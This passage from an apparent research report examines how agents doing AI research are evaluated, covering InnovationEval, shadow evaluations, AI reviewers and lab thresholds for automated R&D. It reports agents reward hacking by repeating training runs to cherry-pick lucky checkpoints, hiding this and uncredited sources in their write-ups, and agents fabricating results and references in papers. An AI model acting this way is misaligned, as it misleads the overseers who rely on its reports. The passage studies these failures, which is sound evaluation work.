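The controlled comparison by Ai and colleagues resembles the top row because it uses one evaluator and two ways to run the search. VeriEvolve belongs in the lower-left cell.

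The same agent, with the same tools, should propose candidates in all four conditions so that the scores are comparable. Otherwise the test would again fail to separate better decisions from better tools. Each condition should also have the same total budget, and writing the evaluator should count toward it. Each run should start with a new copy of the agent, so that it can't imitate an evaluator it saw earlier.

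Gupta and colleagues' baseline would be a sensible loop to supply, because it is simple and hard to beat. Testing a second loop would show whether the result depends on the choice of loop.

The agent should be able to call the supplied evaluator but not read its code. When Ai and colleagues let agents read the evaluator on the signal-processing task, scores rose by an average of 0.093 on the original signals but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. Final scores should therefore come from fresh test cases where the task allows it. The reference evaluator should also be audited. On another version of the signal-processing task, AgentDiscover's score fell from 0.926 to 0.795 after Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed a loophole that allowed reward hacking.

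The task must leave room for improvement. Circle packing would be a poor choice because several systems already reach 2.636, so a good loop and a mediocre one could get nearly the same score. The tester should also report the starting candidate's score. If the starting candidate already scored 35, the agent that wrote both parts would not have improved on it.

Finally, one run per condition is not enough. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the standard deviation between runs was more than 10 points on this scale for a third of the combinations. With a standard deviation of 10 and eight runs per condition, the difference between 80 and 70 would have a standard error of 5 points and be just large enough to detect. The drop in the loss from the loop, from 10 points to 5, depends on all four averages and has a standard error of about 7 points, so eight runs couldn't distinguish it from chance.

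## Judging open-ended research without an answer key

The four-way test needs a reference evaluator to score the final result of every run, but much research has no such evaluator. An agent that studies the personality traits of language models, for example, has to decide what to measure, how much evidence is enough and when to give up on an idea, and no program can check whether the agent decided well. The tester has to compare the work with a human result on the same question, or have people or other models review it.

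### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and a sandbox kept them off the internet.

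Each agent received 3,000 GPU-hours and a definition of success, which was to outscore a strong existing baseline. The agent had to choose the method and experiments itself, and judge whether an improvement in its scores was real.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the in-scope part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. So even with numerical scores, the result depended heavily on decisions people made afterwards. The full report by Owen (2026), which has the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2%.

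Both agents misused their own measurements. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). This can make a useless method look good, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this effect and went ahead anyway. Owen and Bye consider this likely reward hacking, although they can't tell how much was intentional and how much was confusion.

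The write-ups hid most of this. Fable 5's mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both barely acknowledged the earlier work the agents had drawn on, and described their mechanisms in detail even though those mechanisms had little effect. A reader with only the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

Agents that already knew the idea also fell short, so a lack of good ideas can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but didn't acknowledge the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Since SDPO works, the fault was presumably in Fable 5.1's code or its tests of the method. Fable 5 also failed to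 match the published result when given the paper's text.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human discovery, SDPO, for comparison. SDPO may have been unusually hard or easy to match, so the 15% is a poor guide to how agents would do on other problems.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to beat. They then asked researchers who wrote the papers to review the results as they would a conference submission. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. Because the papers are unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

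One question, from the "Personas" paper, was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, from the "TabPFN" paper, was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, even though nobody yet knows the right answers for that data.

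Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPUs and web access. It completed the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the harness. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The published reviews make it possible to separate faults in how the agents measured things from faults in what they concluded and in the ideas themselves:

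| Fault | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Scored a trait mainly by counting words from a list | Tested mostly on artificial changes to the data |
| Conclusion | Claimed a structure among traits from five hand-picked ones | Inferred from a few failed signals that no signal could work |
| Idea | Showed no practical use that an existing technique couldn't serve | Recommended an alarm that closely resembled published ones |

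The word count in the Personas study may have been circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by how often the model used words typical of it. This could raise the count even if the model had only picked up some vocabulary. The agent also used language models as judges, but only to support some of the runs.

In the TabPFN study, the alarm the agent recommended scored better on artificial data than on real data. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random harmful case above a random harmless one, was 0.76 for artificial changes and 0.60 for real ones. Guessing would give 0.5. The agent also compared its alarm with its own version of a rival method, although the original code was public.

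The TabPFN reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the agent's negative conclusion "a huge leap". But he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent's experiments had therefore produced correct results for those signals, but the agent was wrong to extend its conclusion to signals it hadn't tried.

Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it after tests on small or artificial data, and moved on to a weaker one. In the Personas run, the agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper about why they had failed.

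Kirgis and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor judgment and a lack of creativity, though some of their coauthors disagree. Weak measurement probably contributed, because an agent that tests a good idea badly may drop it. But better tests wouldn't have been enough in the TabPFN run. If Nguyen is right about the signals, the agent needed a new idea, and it had more than four days left to look for one.

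#### Reviews the agents didn't use

The agents also had a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the points the human reviewers later made, including the hand-picked traits and the word list, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

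This could mean that the agents had a good evaluator and failed to act on it, or that the AI reviewer rejects everything, like the useless third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers in VerifierBench. Both papers were bad, so either explanation fits the record, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which is right. Including a few strong human papers among the drafts would have shown whether the reviewer could recognise good work.

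Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when their tests failed, and the main agent caught five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The difference may be because the agents in the shadow evaluations had no number to beat, but the models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw mostly the same failures. Sol did find real data that had changed over time, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

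The study's main weakness is that it covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Members of the team add, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the research. They also couldn't test Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in InnovationEval, they may help explain Fable 5's 2% result.

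### Writing the criteria before the research

If agents judge their work badly because they never decide what would count as success, it might help to make them write that down first. *Learning to Evaluate Before Improving* describes AutoSciRub, a system from August 2026 that does this. It breaks a vague instruction into small scientific goals, compares these with the relevant literature and the available data, and then writes a rubric of specific criteria it can check. The agent plans its experiments around the rubric, and the system later checks the report against each criterion and has the agent revise whatever falls short.

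One test of AutoSciRub used *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a set of 40 tasks from ten scientific fields. Experts built each task around a published paper that the agent doesn't see. The agent receives the question, related papers and raw data, and writes a report. A hidden rubric gives different weights to the results that matter. In a task about black holes, for example, reading the data correctly and summarising them counts for 20%, and working out which particle masses they exclude counts for 30%. A score of 50 means that the report is as good as the hidden paper. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Code, averaged 21.5.

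AutoSciRub raised scores on ResearchClawBench by an average of 2.08 points across three models in Codex, and by 2.95 points across three harnesses with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are small compared with the 28.5-point gap between Claude Code's average and the level of the hidden papers. AutoSciRub raised scores by 16.8 points on 20 research tasks from AstaBench, a suite of tests for scientific agents (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2026).

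Better reports don't necessarily mean that AutoSciRub's criteria were good, because it also has the agent check and revise its work, and another round of revision might improve a report whatever the criteria were. AstaBench's scoring may also favour agents that use a checklist. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes the rubrics for a harder set of AstaBench tasks as lists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent ran a significance test or analysed its errors. An agent that works through its own checklist will probably do more of these things, even if the list misses what is scientifically important.

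A controlled comparison could separate these explanations. One group of agents would revise its work using criteria written for its task, and another would make the same number of revisions using a general checklist. If both improved equally, the task-specific criteria would have added nothing.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) compares expert judgments of AI-written papers with verdicts based on rubrics that researchers had fixed before the experts read the papers. The rubric-based verdicts matched all 41 expert judgments on whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but agreement fell to about 69% on scientific quality and impact. The rubrics included conditions that scientists had set, so an agent's own criteria would probably capture less. These results suggest that criteria written in advance can help an agent avoid leaving out something necessary, but are much less reliable for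 deciding whether the finished work is good.

### Automated reviewers

Expert reviews take days, so many developers use a language model as the reviewer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team from those behind Veritas and Double Ratchet, tested whether this is good enough in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Their set-up, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics each. Each agent chose its own research ideas and wrote three papers per topic, which made 117 papers across the three agents.

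The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, an average of 5.42. By this measure, Claude Code's papers matched the typical human submission.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the reviewer's scores for 200 human papers with the conference's decisions:

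| Human papers | Average score from the AI reviewer | Share that the AI reviewer would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the conference | 5.59 | 76% |
| Rejected by the conference | 5.34 | 52% |

On VerifierBench's scale, the acceptance rates give a score of 24 (76 + 48 − 100). The AI reviewer's own scores are no better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The conference accepts about 32% of submissions, so it would have accepted only about 41% of the papers the AI reviewer accepts.

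Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistency in the conference's own decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Even a perfect reviewer would disagree with such decisions fairly often, but that doesn't justify a reviewer that would accept half of the rejected papers.

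For the agents' papers, Zhang and colleagues could also check the code and logs. They had the three agents review all the papers again with access to these files, and the average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to about 0.09. The researchers also inspected every paper themselves:

| Agent | Paper doesn't match the code or results | Invented or incorrect references | Too little experimental evidence |
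|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts would have accepted about 23 of them. These models are several generations old, so fabrication rates may have changed, but a reviewer still needs to see the experiments to check whether they support the paper.

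Access to the files doesn't solve every problem. Codex's papers were mostly honest, but many rested on small pilot studies. Both kinds of AI review also gave papers credit for admitting negative results, which human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. The two agents in the shadow evaluations had three outside review tools, and both gave too much weight to the most lenient, which was again the Stanford Agentic Reviewer.

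#### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (2026), an automated research system, was tested on 107 problems from leading machine-learning conferences. Its main results are scores from the same reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, and from another AI reviewer, ScholarPeer. High scores from ScholarPeer are weak evidence because the system had revised its drafts to satisfy that reviewer. The Stanford reviewer played no part in development, which rules out this problem but not the ones that Zhang and colleagues found.

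The choice of problems also limits what ScientistTwo's successes can show. A published machine-learning paper usually specifies the data, the methods to compare and the metric. Beating the paper's result therefore doesn't show that the system could have chosen the metric itself, and the same is true of benchmarks that supply one.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person sets the research area in one or two sentences, and a coding agent chooses a question and writes a paper on it. AI reviewers rated five such papers as borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared these reviews with human decisions, so they don't show how good the questions were. In development runs, the kind of research the agent did changed with how the area was worded, so the person still influenced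 the choice of question.

### Laboratory tests

An agent can at least run its experiments quickly in computer science, but in much of biology it has to wait for cells to grow or for a laboratory to measure a protein. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) states that the ideal way to evaluate a research plan is to carry it out, but that this is infeasible for open-ended questions that no computer can simulate. The system in that paper grades plans with rubrics instead, which allows fast training, but a plan can satisfy a rubric and still fail in the laboratory.

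Slow tests make it hard to write an evaluator because they delay the discovery of its mistakes. Suppose an agent writes a program to predict which protein designs will work, and a laboratory can test 100 designs a week. To show with 95% confidence that the program accepts fewer than 1% of bad designs, the laboratory would have to test about 300 bad designs and find that the program had accepted none of them, which would take at least three weeks. In VerifierBench, by contrast, an agent had 90 minutes in total to write its evaluator and could test drafts during that time.

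More equipment would shorten each round of tests, but the cells would still need time to grow. An agent that revises its program ten times and needs new measurements each time has to wait for them to grow ten times. It can reuse old measurements to check a revision only while the search stays close to the designs it has already measured, as in the fluorescent-protein experiment behind Janus.

The measurements can also be misleading. A good design may fail because of a contaminated sample, so the laboratory has to repeat tests before using the results as labels. A protein that works in a dish may not work in an animal, so an agent that chooses the dish result as its measure of success might not learn for months or years that the measure was a poor one.

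Other laboratory sciences can be faster. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes agents that ran follow-up experiments on real hardware and improved on the team's published results. A useful metric still often had to combine several objectives with carefully chosen constraints to prevent reward hacking. One complex project needed different metrics for different parts, so the team couldn't plot progress as a single score.

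### Four ways to judge the work

A tester without a reference evaluator can combine several checks:

| Check | Faults it finds | Faults it can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact audit | Invented numbers, or code that differs from the description | An honest study of the wrong thing | Complete code, data and logs |
| Replication | Lucky runs and results that don't recur | A flawed measure that gives the same answer every time | Another set of experiments |
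| Expert review | Circular measures, weak reasoning and unoriginal ideas | Faults in files that the expert didn't open | Days of a specialist's time |
| Later experiments | Findings that fail on new data or in practice | Unoriginal work, which may still hold up | Anything from hours to years |

An artifact audit is a good first check, because the other checks are worth little if the numbers are false. A review article, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts by automated systems passed an automated review, but human reviewers then found invented or unsupported claims in accepted work. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose building the audit into the research system so that readers can trace every claim to its evidence. Software can do part of the auditing. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes agents that examine the code and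 data as well as the paper. The researchers tried these agents on studies of how neural networks work internally.

Replication would have exposed the inflated scores in InnovationEval, since lucky runs don't repeat reliably. It wouldn't have helped with the Personas study, because a second run would produce the same circular word count. Finding that fault required someone to ask whether the count measured the trait at all. For now, people also have to do much of the replicating. The review article reports that no agent succeeded from start to finish on PRBench, a test of reproducing physics papers.

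Expert review catches more than the other checks, but experts' opinions vary, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Several experts who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote the paper would give a more reliable verdict than one who does. A follow-up experiment depends less on opinion. In the TabPFN study, testing the recommended alarm on real instead of artificial data was enough to show how weak it was.

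All four checks assess the research, but an agent that directs its own search needs good judgment during the work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that most systems that run the whole research cycle optimise an internal metric. None of the language-model systems it covers had outside validation of the check that guides the search.

A tester could examine that check by adapting the shadow evaluation. Before starting work, the agent would write down what a successful answer to the question must show. The tester would then apply these criteria to the original authors' unpublished paper and to altered copies with planted faults, such as a circular measure or a comparison with only artificial data. If the criteria are good, the real paper should pass and the copies should fail. A sound paper that uses a different method should also pass, so that the agent isn't rewarded for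 guessing the authors' method. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates model-written rubrics directly, but for reproducing published papers, where the model already has the findings.

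## Setting a threshold for the capability

A *threshold* is a measured level of capability that triggers a decision, such as adding safeguards. VerifierBench and similar tests produce scores, but someone still has to decide which score should prompt a developer to act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research. These are defined by whether AI can replace researchers or speed up progress as a whole, and none mentions writing evaluators.

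### What the companies measure

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to cross its threshold. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress reaches twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason. The earlier pace is the fastest that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

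Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A doubled rate would therefore mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well.

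Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, has one level for faster progress and another for full automation.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research staff, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
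| Google DeepMind | Any team at Google that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

A model that could replace a whole research staff would have to write evaluators, because that is part of the staff's work. The thresholds therefore cover this ability indirectly. However, a developer could cross the acceleration thresholds while people still wrote every evaluator.

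The companies also don't specify how they will measure this. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises OpenAI for reserving that decision for itself. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organisations had tested it for biological and cyber risks, but none had tested it for self-improvement.

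### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it is to apply an acceleration threshold, even with unusual access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

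The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimates of how much faster the index has grown since October 2025 depend on the analysis:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
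| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure is lower with all developers included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

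METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided what counts as success and often written the program that checks it. Scores on such tasks could start to grow twice as fast while agents barely improved at writing evaluators for new objectives.

People who looked at the evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

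METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had apparently already met that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

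### Should evaluator writing have its own threshold?

The case for relying on overall acceleration is that it measures what people are worried about. If AI progress doubles in speed, governments and safety researchers have half as long to prepare, whichever research task the AI took over. An overall measure also avoids guessing which task is holding research back. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, although *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

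A measure of one task can also exaggerate the effect on research as a whole. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa used models to estimate that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. A threshold of eight times as much code would have been a poor measure of the pace of research.

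The opposing argument is that overall progress reacts late, for the reason Cotra gives. In Anthropic's example, for the yearly gain to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold while computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (3³) instead of threefold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, and the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

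√(labour × experiment compute).

With the same amount of computing power, a threefold rate requires 3² = 9 times as much labour. If AI multiplies labour by L, overall progress in this example speeds up by (1 + √L)/2, because half of the normal progress comes from growth in computing power, which stays the same:

| Researchers' labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
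| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

By the time overall progress has doubled, AI is already doing the equivalent of most of the research labour. Cotra thinks the labour multiplier at Anthropic may now be around ten, because ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up. These numbers depend heavily on the model, but overall progress would lag behind AI's contribution to labour in any model where labour is only one of several inputs.

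#### What a test of one task could add

In an earlier review, METR (2026) asked Anthropic for evidence that changes before overall progress does. Anthropic's February risk report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before full automation.

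A test of evaluator writing could be such an early indicator if the task really is a bottleneck. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time writing and checking evaluators, and AI makes the other four fifths of their work ten times as fast. The work that used to take one day then takes

0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 days,

which is 3.6 times as fast. In the simple model above, overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI then made evaluator writing ten times as fast too, labour would speed up tenfold and overall progress by a factor of 2.1. That one change would carry the developer from well below the doubling to just past it. A measure of overall progress would show the effect only afterwards, whereas a test of evaluator writing could detect the new ability first.

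However, the conclusion depends on the one-fifth figure, which is invented. If evaluators took up only 2% of researchers' time, overall progress would already be 2.0 times as fast before AI could write evaluators, and gaining that ability would make little difference. Researchers might also avoid the bottleneck by concentrating on objectives that already have good evaluators.

A separate test would also show which human contribution is disappearing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, covers the evidence that would help governments and the public track AI research automation. According to the primer, AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Writing an evaluator is one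 form of that judgment. A speedup factor can't show whether people in a laboratory still judge the results.

People seem to be handing over supervision quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. High-level supervision could still include writing the evaluator, so the figure doesn't show whether agents can write one themselves.

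On balance, a separate threshold for evaluator-writing seems worth having as an early warning that triggers modest measures, alongside a threshold for overall acceleration that triggers drastic ones. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. But the case for an evaluator-writing threshold would weaken considerably if measurements showed that researchers spend little time on evaluators. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, found that participants disagreed about how far automation could go, and it identifies evidence that could help resolve the disagreement.

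### Six steps for setting a threshold

The following procedure is a proposal, and the numbers in it are examples. It applies to an agent that writes both the evaluator and the search loop.

1. *Name the decision.* Suppose a developer argues that its agents can't pursue new research goals alone, because people write every evaluator. If the agents cross the threshold, the developer must drop that argument, log every search that uses an agent-written evaluator and have someone review the results. Choosing the decision first matters because a false alarm costs little if it leads to more logging, but a lot if it stops a training run.

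2. *Choose the domain.* "Making GPU code faster" is specific enough to test. "Research" isn't, because nobody could draw up a representative sample of research objectives. The developer should choose the domain in which the decision applies, even if another one is easier to score.

3. *Require success after a search.* The agent writes its evaluator, runs a search with it and submits the best candidate. The tester then scores that candidate with the withheld reference evaluator, because agreement on fixed test cases doesn't show how the agent's evaluator holds up during a search.

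4. *Set the allowed human help.* General advice that people wrote before choosing the tasks can be part of the agent's normal equipment. Advice on a particular objective counts as help, and so does using the reference evaluator to reject the agent's bad drafts. Otherwise the threshold would measure the people and the agent together.

5. *Add a margin for weak elicitation.* A change of harness doubled one model's score on VerifierBench, so a single set-up can badly underestimate an agent. The developer should act at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous.

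6. *Fix a retest date.* The date should come from the pace of progress, and a new model or a much better harness should bring it forward.

The third step needs an exact definition of success. The tester could express the agent's improvement as a share of the improvement from the same budget with a supplied evaluator and loop. In the invented numbers of the four-way test, the search reached 80 with both parts supplied and 35 when the agent wrote both. If the starting candidate scored 20, the agent achieved

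(35 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 25%

of the possible gain. A tester who required 80% would want a final score of at least 68. Double Ratchet's developers used a similar measure.

Each objective then counts as one success or failure. Repeating the search on each objective and using the median result would prevent one lucky run from counting as a success. The threshold is a success rate across objectives, such as 50%.

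Anthropic's schedule for risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, is a useful comparison for the retest date. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, it also analyses that model separately within 30 days. Outside checks take longer, and METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, sixteen weeks later. If progress is twice as fast as before, Anthropic made as much progress in those weeks as it once made in about seven months.

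Retests may also need new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once an agent succeeds on nearly every objective in a test, the test can no longer show whether the agent has improved.

### Deciding with 30 tasks

A test with 30 objectives leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the agent succeeds on 18, a rate of 60%. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate which true success rates are compatible with such a result. For an observed rate p on n tasks, its ends are

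(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, the formula becomes

(0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128,

which gives an interval from 42% to 75%.

If the threshold is 50%, this result doesn't show whether the agent is above or below it, because the interval runs from 42% to 75%. What the developer should do depends on what it has to prove. Under a rule that adds safeguards only when the agent has demonstrably crossed the threshold, the developer adds none, because the lower end of the interval is below 50%. Under a rule that dismisses the concern only when the agent is demonstrably below the threshold, the developer can't dismiss it, because the upper end is above 50%.

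The same 18 successes therefore justify opposite actions, depending on which rule the developer adopted. With 30 tasks, the range of inconclusive results is wide:

| Threshold | Demonstrably below | Inconclusive | Demonstrably above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 9 successes | 10 to 20 | 21 to 30 |
| 35% | 0 to 5 successes | 6 to 15 | 16 to 30 |

The margin for elicitation lowers the threshold. Suppose a success rate of 50% would be dangerous, and better harnesses raised the rate by 15 points on practice tasks. The developer would then act at 35%, and 18 successes would be enough to trigger safeguards under either rule.

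Using more tasks also narrows the interval. If the agent succeeded on 72 of 120 objectives, again 60%, the interval would run from 51% to 68%, with its lower end just above the 50% threshold.

A developer should decide in advance what to do after an inconclusive result. One reasonable proposal is to require stronger evidence for more disruptive safeguards. Less disruptive measures, such as logging and reviewing searches, would start whenever the developer couldn't show that the agent was below the threshold. More disruptive ones, such as delaying a release, would require either the whole interval to be above the threshold or a second test with more tasks.

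Companies have already faced both kinds of decision. OpenAI rated earlier models at the lower High level, then announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model. It could reach that conclusion without proof that the model has the capability.

METR's main estimate for Anthropic is similarly inconclusive. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the index alone can't establish whether progress has doubled. Anthropic's August statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", reports that a central estimate was below 2. An estimate of 1.97 is also below 2, but it is almost no evidence that the true figure is. According to Brinsa, METR thinks "roughly two" would have been more informative.

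#### When the agent fails every task

If the agent fails all 30 tasks, the developer mainly needs to know how high the true success rate could still be. An agent that succeeds at a rate r fails 30 independent tasks with probability (1 − r)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate is about 10%. If the tasks are representative and the elicitation was good, this is low enough to conclude that the agent falls below a 35% threshold. It is not low enough if rare successes matter, because an agent with a 10% success rate would succeed on about 100 of 1,000 objectives. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 tasks with no successes.

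Rare successes matter more if someone can identify them. If the agent's evaluator is wrong on 900 of 1,000 objectives and nobody knows which, the 100 good results will be hard to find. A user who can test each final result separately can find them, which is another reason to state what human help is allowed.

#### Related tasks count for less

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but real test sets often contain groups of similar tasks, such as five that all involve packing shapes into a container. An agent that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong for the same reason.

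Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1)c,

where m is the size of each group and c is the correlation between results within a group. With 30 tasks in six groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the test carries about as much information as ten independent tasks. A success rate of 60% then has an interval from 31% to 83%. Running each task ten times makes the result for that task more reliable, but it doesn't turn 30 objectives into 300.

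### VeriEvolve's cutoff of 0.85

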